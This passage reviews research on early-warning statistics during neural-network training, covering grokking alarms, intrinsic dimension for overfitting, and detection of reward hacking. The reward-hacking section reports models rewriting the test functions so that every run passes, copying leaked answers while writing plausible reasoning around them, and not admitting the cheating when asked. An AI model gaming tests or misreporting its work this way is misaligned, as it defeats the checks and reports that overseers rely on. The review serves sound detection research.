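Howe calibrated the rule on one set of runs, then tested it unchanged on new ones. The rule predicted that copying would begin between 825 and 1,125 steps after the signal crossed its threshold. This was correct in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetitive text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

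Howe then found settings where this did not hold. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size lengthened the wait by a factor of about 2.3. Across 80 runs, the signal fired fairly consistently at about 84% of the way to the onset of copying. A rule based on that proportion predicted all five runs at another new learning rate. A fixed lead time measured on one training setup is therefore not a reliable guide to another, which is a further reason to be wary of Billa's figure of 49,000 steps.

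The alarm had gone off falsely in every run without copying on the artificial language, so Howe changed it to require both the internal signal and an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. This combination produced no false alarms in ten such runs, and its median lead was 1,900 steps. Across all 33 runs that Howe built so that copying could not develop, the appropriate version of the alarm never fired, though 33 runs cannot rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 9%.

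This approach requires someone to know the component in advance, and Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor of this kind. Effective rank doesn't require that knowledge, but so far it has not given advance warning of a new capability.

### Overfitting and exhausted training

During fine-tuning, a developer may also want a warning that the model has stopped gaining ability or has begun to memorise its examples. Ruppik and colleagues (2025) tried using intrinsic dimension for this in *Less is More*. They sampled up to 60,000 token representations, applied the TwoNN estimator to the 128 nearest neighbours of each, and averaged the results.

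The average dimension depends on what the model is being trained on. Fine-tuning RoBERTa, an older language model, on dialogues between people clearly lowered the average dimension on unseen dialogues from the same collection, but barely changed it on Reddit comments or Wikipedia text.

They then followed a model that keeps track of what a user wants during a conversation, over six runs with different random seeds. The loss on held-out data reached its minimum after about 7,500 batches, which is normally a sign to stop training. But accuracy kept improving and the dimension kept falling until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches. In this case the dimension was a better guide to when to stop than the held-out loss, and it needed no labelled data.

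A second model, based on BERT, learned to recognise emotions in dialogue. Its average dimension dropped from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then climbed back to about 8. Held-out loss rose over the same period, a sign of overfitting. One measure of the model's ability, which gives each emotion equal weight, kept improving for about three passes, while another, which gives common emotions more weight, declined after the second.

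These results suggest that intrinsic dimension is a useful extra measure during fine-tuning. The timing does not support Ruppik and colleagues' stronger claim that a sustained fall in dimension "reliably predicts" better generalisation. In the conversation model, the dimension levelled off at the same time as accuracy. They measured the emotion model only once per pass through the training data, and its dimension and held-out loss changed direction at the same measurement. In their grokking runs, the dimension dropped as accuracy on new examples started to rise. *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022) had already reported that these two changes happen together.

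They also set no rule in advance for what counts as levelling off or turning upwards, so a false alarm rate can't be calculated. Even with a rule, a real rise may be hard to distinguish from noise. The estimated dimension rose by about 0.75 during overfitting, but in a separate check on RoBERTa, adding a small amount of random noise to the representations changed it by more than 1.

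## What have tests on grokking shown about lead time and false alarms?

Several statistics typically change about 1,000 steps before a grokking network reaches near-perfect accuracy on new examples, but this lead time overstates their usefulness as alarms. In the most complete test, half of the runs that did not grok produced false alarms. In other experiments, accuracy on new examples had often started to rise by the time the statistic changed.

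### Why researchers test alarms on grokking

Most of these experiments use clock arithmetic. The network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 + 50 becomes 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. Researchers train the network on 20% to 50% of them and test it on the rest. A small transformer typically memorises its training questions within a few hundred steps but takes thousands more to generalise.

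In grokking, accuracy on new questions jumps suddenly enough for researchers to identify when it happens, and the runs need little computing power. Wang and colleagues did all their experiments on one computer with a laptop graphics card. Their alarm fires at ten times a run's own baseline. Some runs fail to generalise within their training budget, so researchers can count false alarms, but Billa's experiments had almost no such runs.

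Grokking is an easy test in other respects. The researcher knows which ability is coming, has every possible test question for it, and chooses training settings that make the delay long. An alarm that fails this test is unlikely to work on a commercial model, and it might not work there even if it passes.

### An alarm based on output probabilities

The alarm that Wang and colleagues built measures how predictably the network's outputs are changing:

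1. Every two steps, record the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training questions.
2. Summarise the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.
3. For each window of 500 steps, find the linear rule that best predicts the next set of quantiles from the recent ones.
4. Use a simplified version of that rule to reconstruct the whole window from its starting point, and compare the result with what happened.

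The statistic is the size of the errors relative to the size of the data:

residual = √(sum of squared errors) / √(sum of squared values)

The residual is near zero when a simple rule describes the window well, and high when the outputs are changing in a more complicated way, which could mean the network is reorganising.

The main test used two-layer transformers trained for up to 6,000 steps. A run counted as grokking at the first step where it reached 99% accuracy on new questions. Wang and colleagues left out the runs with the strongest weight decay, which generalised early, at around step 1,500 on average. That left 5 runs with grokking and 12 without.

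| Alarm fires when the residual is | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline, once | 100% (5 of 5) | 92% (11 of 12) | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times baseline, in two consecutive windows | 80% (4 of 5) | 50% (6 of 12) | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times baseline, once | 40% (2 of 5) | 25% (3 of 12) | not given |

They chose the middle rule. Its 95% confidence intervals are 28% to 99.5% for sensitivity, 21% to 79% for the false alarm rate, and 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead. With only four correct alarms, the last interval runs from the shortest lead, which is less than a third of one window, to the longest. The published figures imply that the four leads were about 140, 570, 1,560 and 2,430 steps, and that the alarm in the fifth run came about 230 steps after grokking.

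The main result is an AUROC of about 0.93, meaning that when each run with grokking was paired with each run without it, the run with grokking scored higher in 56 of the 60 pairs. The AUROC and the table can't be measuring the same thing, because a rule with 40% sensitivity at a 25% false alarm rate limits the AUROC to 0.85, even if every looser threshold worked perfectly. The AUROC probably compares whole runs, while the table counts an alarm as correct only if it came before grokking, so the table is the better guide for a developer.

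The chosen rule also failed on a second set of random seeds. It never fired in those 16 runs, although 5 of them grokked. Across both sets, it gave a timely warning in 4 of the 10 runs that grokked and a false alarm in 6 of the 23 that didn't.

Some of the false alarms may have been responses to slow progress towards grokking. Runs were classed as not grokking if they failed to generalise within 6,000 steps, but without weight decay some seeds take more than 500,000. Even if those runs would have grokked eventually, an alarm half a million steps early would be no more useful than a false one.

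A much simpler statistic, the total size of the network's weights, was better than the residual at identifying which runs would grok. On a pool of 22 runs, the highest weight size had an AUROC of 0.98. The highest residual had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing, because runs without grokking can have high residuals too. However, the residual was more useful for timing. When Wang and colleagues set both alarms' thresholds to aim for a 50% false alarm rate, the weight-size alarm never fired, while the residual alarm gave a timely warning in three of four runs, with a median lead of 274 steps.

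Some evidence suggests that a high residual marks a real change in the network. Altering the weights by 1% disturbed accuracy about three times as much during high-residual periods as during low-residual ones, though this comparison used only nine runs. The alarm also fired on clock multiplication, but with a shorter lead time. It failed in some settings, such as when the network trained on half of all questions.

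The experiment most relevant to geometry alarms tested the same alarm procedure on different inputs from four runs that grokked. With output log-probabilities, the alarm fired in all four runs, and in two of them it fired before grokking. With the network's raw output scores, it fired only after grokking. With the network's hidden states, which are its internal representations, it never fired.

Wang and colleagues rightly caution that hidden states may still contain useful information. They designed the procedure for one number per question, and the hidden-state version had to fit about 1,900 values at each moment instead of 19. Still, the result suggests that a developer who has the correct answers should try monitoring outputs before representations.

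### Spectral entropy of the representations

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for representations in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They trained one-layer transformers on clock addition and computed the normalised spectral entropy on 512 training questions every 200 steps. The entropy started at about 0.78 and fell to about 0.61 by the time the networks grokked, at step 14,360 on average. They say it dropped below 0.609 before grokking in all 10 runs, by an average of 1,020 steps.

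The paper's own results contradict part of this claim. The threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking, but individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some were still above the threshold when they grokked. In a five-run replication, three runs were above 0.609 at that point.

The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which fires when the entropy falls by more than 0.05 within five measurements, or 1,000 steps. That rule fired before grokking in all 10 runs. On a second task, combining permutations of five objects, it fired before grokking in only 5 of 10 runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the shorter delay before grokking on that task, where it came at about step 4,400.

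In one clear case, entropy also fell without grokking. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without attention, was trained on clock addition with a smaller modulus. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its accuracy on new questions stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. An alarm based on the entropy threshold would have been a false alarm.

Variance concentrated in different directions in the two architectures. Transformers can solve clock arithmetic by representing numbers as waves, much as an angle describes a position on a clock face. In the transformers, entropy fell as the main directions of the representations lined up with these waves, and the average correlation between entropy and alignment was −0.82. In the MLP, the main directions hardly lined up with the waves at all. A fall in spectral entropy indicates that variance is concentrating in fewer directions, but not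 whether those directions are useful for the task.

Truong and colleagues conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. Ten runs in which entropy fell and the model grokked can't establish that the fall is necessary. However, mixing the representations of different questions during training to keep the entropy from falling did delay grokking.

They also fitted a formula for forecasting the event:

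remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

If the entropy is 0.1 above the threshold, the method predicts grokking in about 5,500 steps. But the 95% prediction interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so grokking could also be imminent. The paper's mean warning time of 12,370 steps starts from the first forecast within 20% of the step at which grokking occurred, and nobody can identify that forecast until the run is over. The reported average error of 4.1% applies just before grokking, when simply predicting that grokking is imminent would also give a low error.

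### Separation between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups representations by their correct answer and measures how well separated the groups are:

ILDR = average squared distance between group centres / average squared distance of examples from their own centre

The ratio rises when examples with the same answer move closer together or when groups with different answers move apart. Golwala computes it on questions outside the training set, so memorising the training questions doesn't inflate it. The alarm fires when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

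In eight runs on modular multiplication, the alarm always came before the network reached 95% accuracy on new questions, by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation 250). An alternative alarm based on falling weight size came an average of 450 steps after the network reached that accuracy, and another based on slow changes in the gradient ranged from 2,300 steps before to 6,500 steps after.

Calculating this ratio requires new questions with known answers, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. In a separate set of five runs, Golwala recorded accuracy on new questions 200 steps after the alarm as 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing. A rule that fired when accuracy passed 10% might therefore have given much the same warning.

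The lead also shrank as grokking became faster. It was 3,400 steps when the network trained on 20% of the questions and 500 steps at 30%. At 40%, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and at 50% the two coincided. Each figure comes from a single run.

The longest lead was 14,800 steps, on the task of combining permutations. That was only 2,200 steps more than the weight-size alarm, which led by 12,600 steps in the same run.

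All of the ordinary runs grokked, so they cannot be used to estimate a false alarm rate. The nearest substitute is an experiment in which Golwala cut the learning rate of three networks tenfold when the alarm fired. Two of them had not grokked by step 20,000, so a well-separated representation did not guarantee that generalisation would follow soon.

### The rank of the weights falls late

Mehendale and Chopra (2026) report the opposite order for weights in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. They trained one-layer transformers from 30 seeds and tracked the effective rank of several weight matrices, computed from singular values. Every transformer memorised its training data within 250 steps. Twenty-nine of them reached 95% accuracy on new questions, the paper's threshold for grokking, between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

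In the matrix that feeds the transformer's MLP block, the effective rank fell twice. The first fall, to about 60% of the initial value, happened by about step 4,000 as weight decay erased the random starting weights. It had nothing to do with grokking, but a simple alarm for falling rank would have fired then in every run.

The second fall was steepest about 900 steps after grokking, whether grokking came early or late. Mehendale and Chopra defined this delay using the first 15 seeds, then measured it on 15 new ones, where it averaged 850 steps. The test on new seeds makes this result more trustworthy than most in this area.

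The rank tracks grokking reasonably well. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, it fell by about 60% in the transformers that grokked and by 15% to 23% in seven that did not. But it did not indicate early on which runs would grok. At step 5,000, before any network had generalised, it took an average of 73.5 directions to account for 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared singular values in the 29 networks that later grokked, and 75 in the one network with the same settings that did not.

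In separate MLPs, the rank rose slightly until grokking and began to fall about 6,400 steps later. It fell after grokking in all 45 runs, across three arithmetic tasks.

The size of this late fall depended on a small constant that the optimiser uses to prevent division by zero. Mehendale and Chopra continued training three MLPs from step 20,000 with different values of this constant. The effective rank fell to 105 with the standard value of 10⁻⁸, but rose to 118 with 10⁻⁶. A developer could therefore see the effective rank fall or rise in the same network depending on a setting that few people would think to check.

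Another common way of counting dimensions, removing the weakest directions from a weight matrix until accuracy drops, can also mislead. In the MLPs, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of the accuracy fell from 110 to 65 after grokking, but the number needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at about 122. The network was still using nearly all its directions, but its outputs now favored the right answers strongly enough that it could lose many directions and still be accurate.

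### Does forcing the rank down speed up grokking?

If falling rank caused grokking, forcing the rank down in advance should make grokking happen earlier. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by replacing one weight matrix with the product of two narrower ones, which limits its rank to their shared width. Splitting a matrix changes training even when the shared width doesn't limit the rank, so they compared each rank-limited matrix with a split matrix of full width, using five transformers per setting.

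| Maximum rank | MLP input matrix: runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking | Embedding matrix: runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (split matrix) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | none |

The mean step counts include only the runs that grokked, so they make the harsher caps look better than they were. A finished transformer needs only about 13 directions of the MLP input matrix and 8 of the embedding matrix, which turns each input symbol into numbers. Caps of 16 or more therefore left enough directions for the solution, but did not make grokking faster or more reliable.

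In the separate MLPs, splitting the matrix without limiting its rank brought grokking forward from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. When the rank of the split matrix was capped at 32, grokking came at about step 4,100. The cap therefore more than doubled the time to grokking relative to the proper control, the split matrix with no cap, although it seems to make grokking three times faster when compared with the ordinary network.

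These experiments are good evidence that low-rank weights do not by themselves produce grokking. Compression at the right moment could still play a role, because a network may need spare directions to find a solution and be able to discard them only afterwards. The experiments also limit the rank of the weights, not of the activations. For an alarm, whether a statistic causes grokking matters less than whether it changes beforehand, and the weight rank falls most steeply after grokking.

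### Trying many detectors

Mehendale and Chopra also looked for an alarm that would work without answers to new questions. They tried 63 combinations of statistic, baseline period and threshold on the MLPs, using 15 runs that grokked and 5 trained on randomly shuffled answers, which leave no general rule to learn.

Only one combination of statistic, baseline and threshold raised an alarm before grokking in every run that grokked and raised none in the control runs. It tracked the size of the gradient, with a baseline of 5,000 steps and a threshold three standard deviations above the baseline average. Its median lead time was 2,500 steps.

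The alarm that had no false alarms in five controls became unreliable after small changes to the length of its baseline. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, it fired in all five controls. With 10,000 steps, it fired early in only 3 of 15 runs and falsely in 3 of 5 controls. Mehendale and Chopra call the finding exploratory because they tried so many combinations. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in five controls would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 45%.

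Gradient size is not a measure of geometry either. The effective rank of the weights and two related spectral measures moved before grokking in at most 2 of 15 runs, and their median delays ranged from 8,000 to 23,500 steps.

Another candidate would have looked like an excellent alarm if it had not been tested on controls. It measures how closely each unit's weights resemble a single wave, the pattern of the generalising solution. In the MLPs it always fired before grokking, with a median lead of up to 10,000 steps. But it nearly always fired as soon as the baseline period ended, so the lead depended mainly on the length of that period. Baselines of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 steps gave leads of 10,000, 7,500 and 2,500 steps. The measure also fired in every control, for both MLPs and transformers.

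### Curvature and attention heads

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures the shape of the loss instead of the shape of the representations. The method takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returns to the same starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. The "commutator defect" is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, adjusted for step size. It is zero if the order makes no difference, and it grows when the first step substantially changes the slope that the second follows.

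Xu tested this on two tasks other than clock arithmetic: translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm fired when the defect exceeded both ten times its baseline and a fixed minimum. Of the 12 command runs that grokked, it fired before grokking in 11 and missed one. It also fired before grokking in at least 14 of 15 bracket runs. The longest lead was 112,000 steps.

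These long leads have the same weakness as Billa's. In the command runs, the alarm fired between steps 700 and 3,000, whether grokking came at step 1,700 or step 115,000. Xu emphasises that the lead grows faster than the time to grokking, as a power law with an exponent of 1.18. But an alarm that fired at step 1,000 in every run would also give an exponent of about 1.2, calculated from the fastest and slowest runs.

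False alarms also seem likely. In earlier clock-arithmetic runs that did not grok, Xu found that curvature still grew 30- to 50-fold, well above the tenfold criterion.

A second statistic in the paper is the share of the weights' movement that lies along one direction. In one bracket run, this share began to fall 2,300 steps before grokking, but in the command runs it kept rising through and after grokking. An alarm tuned on one task would therefore have failed on the other.

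*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) measures the average similarity between the attention patterns of a transformer's heads and how much the entropy of those patterns varies from head to head. Computing both statistics every ten steps added only about 3% to training time. In a typical run, the similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy stayed high. The rise looks more like a sign that grokking is happening than an advance warning, and the later fall could set off an alarm long after the network had learned the task.

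### Why some studies find a lead and others a lag

Truong and colleagues found that the spectral entropy of activations drops before grokking, but Mehendale and Chopra found that the effective rank of weights drops after it. Much of this disagreement could come from which point on a falling curve each team counted as the drop and how each defined grokking.

In the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, the second fall in rank began about 1,900 steps before accuracy on new questions reached 95% and was steepest about 900 steps after. In 28 of 29 runs, the fall began only after accuracy had first reached 10%, and accuracy averaged 34% by then. The start of the fall therefore came before 95% accuracy but usually after the first clear improvement, so whether it leads grokking depends on which of these counts as grokking.

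The studies that report a lead count a model as having grokked only once its accuracy is high. Golwala uses a threshold of 95%, while Wang and colleagues and Truong and colleagues use 99%. Leads of about 1,000 steps therefore probably include some time when accuracy was already rising. This can't explain every early alarm, since the longest lead in the residual test was over 2,400 steps, but it makes the typical lead much less useful.

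The difference between activations and weights may account for some of the rest, because the spectrum of the activations can narrow before any single weight matrix loses much rank. Mehendale and Chopra have indirect evidence for this. In three of the four weight matrices they followed closely, the number of directions that the outputs depended on was halfway through its fall 740 to 960 steps before grokking, well before the steepest fall in effective rank. However, accuracy on new questions was already about 60% by then. Ruppik and colleagues likewise found that the intrinsic dimension of activations dropped as accuracy began to rise. Tracking both spectra at the same checkpoints of the same runs would test the explanation directly.

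Architecture matters too, but neither a fall in activation entropy nor a fall in weight rank would have been a dependable warning of grokking for MLPs in general. In the MLP that Truong and colleagues trained, activation entropy collapsed without grokking. The MLPs that Mehendale and Chopra trained grokked while their weight rank was close to its maximum. These results don't contradict each other, because the two designs differed in other ways.

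### The controls usually differ in weight decay

The measured false alarm rates are hard to interpret because most of the controls, the runs that did not grok, also had different training settings from the runs that did. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, every run at the standard weight decay grokked, so the 12 controls must have used weaker weight decay. Six of the seven transformer controls in Mehendale and Chopra also had weaker weight decay, and Xu's controls for the two language-like tasks had none.

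This is a problem because weight decay largely determines whether a network groks. Almost none of the transformers that Verma trained grokked at very low weight decay, and nearly all did by 0.1. A developer could have used the weight decay setting to separate most of the successful runs from the failures before training started. A statistic that separates them may only reflect weight decay. Weight decay also shrinks weights directly, which could explain why total weight size had an AUROC of 0.98.

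The natural controls are runs that fail by chance under the same settings as successful runs, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Mehendale and Chopra had one such run. More should be easy to produce, because Verma puts the boundary between failure and success at a weight decay of about 0.016. Near that value, some seeds should grok within the training budget while others do not.

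## Can geometry reveal reward hacking?

Some geometric measurements can separate responses that exploit the reward from honest ones, but only because researchers designed them to detect a particular kind of cheating. The studies reporting these successes did not test a general statistic such as effective rank, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would work.

### How often models still cheat

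Reward hacking remains common in finished models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Rates across the 20 models tested ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*.

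Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't help much. In experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model.

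These tests can't show when in training the cheating began. That requires measurements during reinforcement learning.

### A reward model as a measuring device

One line of research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

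1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Training then adjusts the language model to raise its score from the reward model. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so it can pick up accidental patterns. For example, people often prefer detailed answers, and if the reward model gives higher scores for length itself, the language model will learn to pad its answers.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove such patterns by making the reward model compress each answer. It first turns the prompt and answer into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation, and then computes the reward from that list alone. Training maximises

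(accuracy in predicting human choices) − β × (information kept about the text)

A detail that doesn't help predict people's choices adds to the penalty without improving accuracy, so training tends to discard it. The constant β sets how strong the compression is.

Miao and colleagues looked for reward hacking by placing the language model's responses from before and after reinforcement learning in this latent space. Most of the responses that showed signs of hacking were far from the ones the model gave before reinforcement learning.

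Effective rank usually describes the network being trained. Here the representations come from the reward model, which stays fixed while the language model's responses change. The statistic therefore can't drift because of changes in the reward model, but the alarm can react only after the language model's behaviour has changed.

### From clusters to outliers

The 2024 paper summarises the shift with a cluster separation index:

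1. Group the later responses into clusters, using an algorithm (DBSCAN) that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
2. For each cluster, measure the distance d from its centre to the nearest earlier response.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses n in the cluster, and add the results.

index = sum of n × d

Suppose 90 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest earlier response, and 10 others form a cluster whose centre is 8 away. The index is 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125. If all 100 responses had been in the first cluster, it would have been 50.

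Miao and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, against a standard reward model and computed the index on its responses to a set of requests for help. The index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They acknowledge that the method has some delay and requires generating responses to test prompts. Doubling the number of responses also doubles the index, so a threshold from one set-up can't be used in another. DBSCAN normally leaves isolated points out of every cluster, so a few scattered cases of hacking might not affect the index.

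Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with the share of responses that are improbably far from the earlier ones. They measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance, D:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the latent representation of a new response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the earlier responses' representations. The formula measures the distance from s to μ relative to how widely the earlier representations spread in each direction.

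For example, suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the earlier responses are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first dimension and 0.5 along the second.

| New response | Position | Ordinary distance from centre | D² | Chance of being at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 32% |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 0.03% |

Response B is closer to the centre but much more unusual, because the earlier responses hardly vary in the direction in which it lies. The probabilities assume that the earlier responses follow a normal distribution, so D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. A response counts as an outlier if its probability is below 1%, which in two dimensions means a D² above 9.2. If 12 of 200 responses exceed that cutoff, the Mahalanobis outlier share is 6%, compared with about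 1% if nothing had changed.

Miao and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with two simpler measures on one model and dataset. The Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the rest, while the two groups overlapped heavily on ordinary distance. The angle between representations was close to zero for all responses.

### Curves instead of error rates

The 2025 paper covers four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Miao and colleagues report that hacked responses were farther out than normal ones in all four models and across 15 datasets.

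GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked by checking for severe repetition, refusals of harmless requests and off-topic answers. These are common results of reward hacking, but responses from a model that had deteriorated for some other reason could receive the same labels.

In the runs that used a standard reward model, the outlier share stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. Because the statistic counts outliers, its rise necessarily coincided with their appearance, as Miao and colleagues observe. Better evidence comes from a separate comparison, in which GPT-4 judged that answers from these runs got worse late in training. The paper shows curves and distributions but does not report sensitivity, false alarm rate or lead time.

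Using the outlier share to decide when to stop training Llama 2 gave better answers than training to the end. It also worked better than the usual remedy, a penalty that keeps the model's word choices close to those it started with. The experiment would need a comparison with stopping at a fixed step to show that the geometry was responsible.

In the runs closest to negative controls, the language model trained against the compressed reward model on requests for help. Miao and colleagues saw no explicit hacking in these runs, and the outlier share stayed low. But the same network supplied both the reward and the alarm, so a flaw in it could have affected both. In other runs, they added the distance to the training objective as a penalty, which makes a low value even harder to interpret.

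The 1% cutoff can flag far more than 1% of ordinary responses, because developers have to estimate the mean and covariance from a sample. The compressed representations had 128 or 256 coordinates. With 128, D² averages 128 for ordinary responses and the cutoff is about 168, provided that the mean and covariance are known exactly. If developers estimated them from 500 earlier responses, new responses from an unchanged model would have an average D² of about 173, and more than half would count as outliers. With 5,000 earlier responses, about 2% would.

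Two further steps in the method make the true rate hard to predict. Miao and colleagues discard earlier responses that are far from the centre so that the rest look more like a normal distribution. This makes the earlier responses look less spread out than they were, so later responses seem farther from the centre. They also transform the representations in a way that makes hacked responses stand out more. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the cutoff on runs without hacking.

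The method also does not carry over to standard reward models, where outliers in the latent space were more scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking. Miao and colleagues conclude that the pattern is unique to their compressed space. This is a serious limitation for geometry alarms in general, because it suggests that distance from the region earlier responses occupied indicates hacking only in a space trained for that purpose.

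### A direction for shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, examined the internals of two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, while training them on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it.

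Both models went through the same three phases in all five random seeds. For about the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own solutions failed the new tests. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25. Honest solutions rarely worked, so the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail. By the end of the 200-step run, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of the test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

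To find a direction for the concept of a shortcut, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences with the same structure but different intentions. In one pair, a support worker closes tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, or fixes the underlying problem. None of the pairs involved programming. The researchers ran 60 of them through the model, took the representation of each sentence's last token, and averaged the differences:

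direction = average of (shortcut sentence − honest sentence)

A response's shortcut score is the dot product of its representation with this direction. On the 20 held-out pairs, the shortcut sentence always scored higher than the honest one.

They then recomputed the direction after reinforcement learning, both in models that could rewrite the tests during training and in models that could not. In both cases, its cosine similarity with the original direction was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated were just as stable. Learning to cheat therefore barely changed how the models represented these concepts.

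The average shortcut score, which measures how strongly responses express the shortcut direction, rose with the rate of cheating but stayed flat in models that could not rewrite the tests. The score distinguished cheating responses from others with an AUROC of 97.0%, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style reached only 51% to 57%, little better than chance.

### One direction against the whole cloud

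A calculation shows why effective rank could miss a change that the shortcut score detects easily. Suppose a model's responses vary along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and cheating shifts a response only along the shortcut direction. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 97% corresponds to a shift of about 2.66 standard deviations.

| Share of responses that cheat | Average shortcut score | Effective rank |
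|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 99 |
| 100% | 2.66 | 100 |

Effective rank falls by 1% when half the responses cheat, far less than it moves in ordinary training. When every response cheats, effective rank returns to its starting value, because centring the data removes a shift that all the responses share. Real cheating probably changes more than one direction. If the model uses the same trick every time, for instance, its responses may become so similar that effective rank falls substantially. The stable concept directions don't rule this out.

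A different weakness of the directed measurement is that someone has to choose the right concept. Wu and Tang tried three. The deception score rose only slightly, and its values for cheating and honest responses overlapped considerably, so it would have been a poor alarm for reward hacking. The score for awareness of being evaluated rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama.

The coding task was also an easy test. A cheating response contained a rewritten test function, so a simple text search would have found it. The search would have given a warning about 25 steps before the cheating began to succeed, because the models were already rewriting tests at the first step. Wu and Tang describe the task as a stress test and say that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening in the representations.

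They also scored individual responses, without setting a rule for when to raise an alarm about a run. An alarm could average the scores of the 256 responses in each training step. Under the table's assumptions, a cheating rate of 10% would raise this average by about four standard errors, so the alarm might detect even a modest amount of cheating. But the 256 responses came from only 16 problems, and variation between problems would make the average noisier than those assumptions imply.

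### Gradient fingerprints

Cheating that leaves no obvious mark in the text is a harder test. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied it in three tasks. The maths prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, so the model could copy it and write plausible reasoning around it. The programming task leaked a hint in a similar way. The logic task leaked nothing, but its questions were multiple choice, so the model could guess.

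For maths and programming, a response counted as honest if the model was still right when the correct hint was replaced with a wrong one, and as cheating if it was right only with the correct hint. On the logic questions, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

Their method examines how training on a response would change the model:

1. Calculate the gradient for the response.
2. Keep only the gradient for a small set of added weights in the five layers where the representations change most.
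3. Compress the result to 1,024 numbers by random projection, and scale it to a length of one. This is the fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters, and have an expert inspect the 16 responses closest to each centre to decide which cluster is the cheating one.

GPT-5.3 played the expert in the experiments.

The study also makes a direct comparison with representations from the same layers. The table gives F1 scores on the maths task. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged responses that are flagged correctly), and a perfect method scores 1.

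| Training step | Gradient clusters | Representation clusters | Linear classifier on representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

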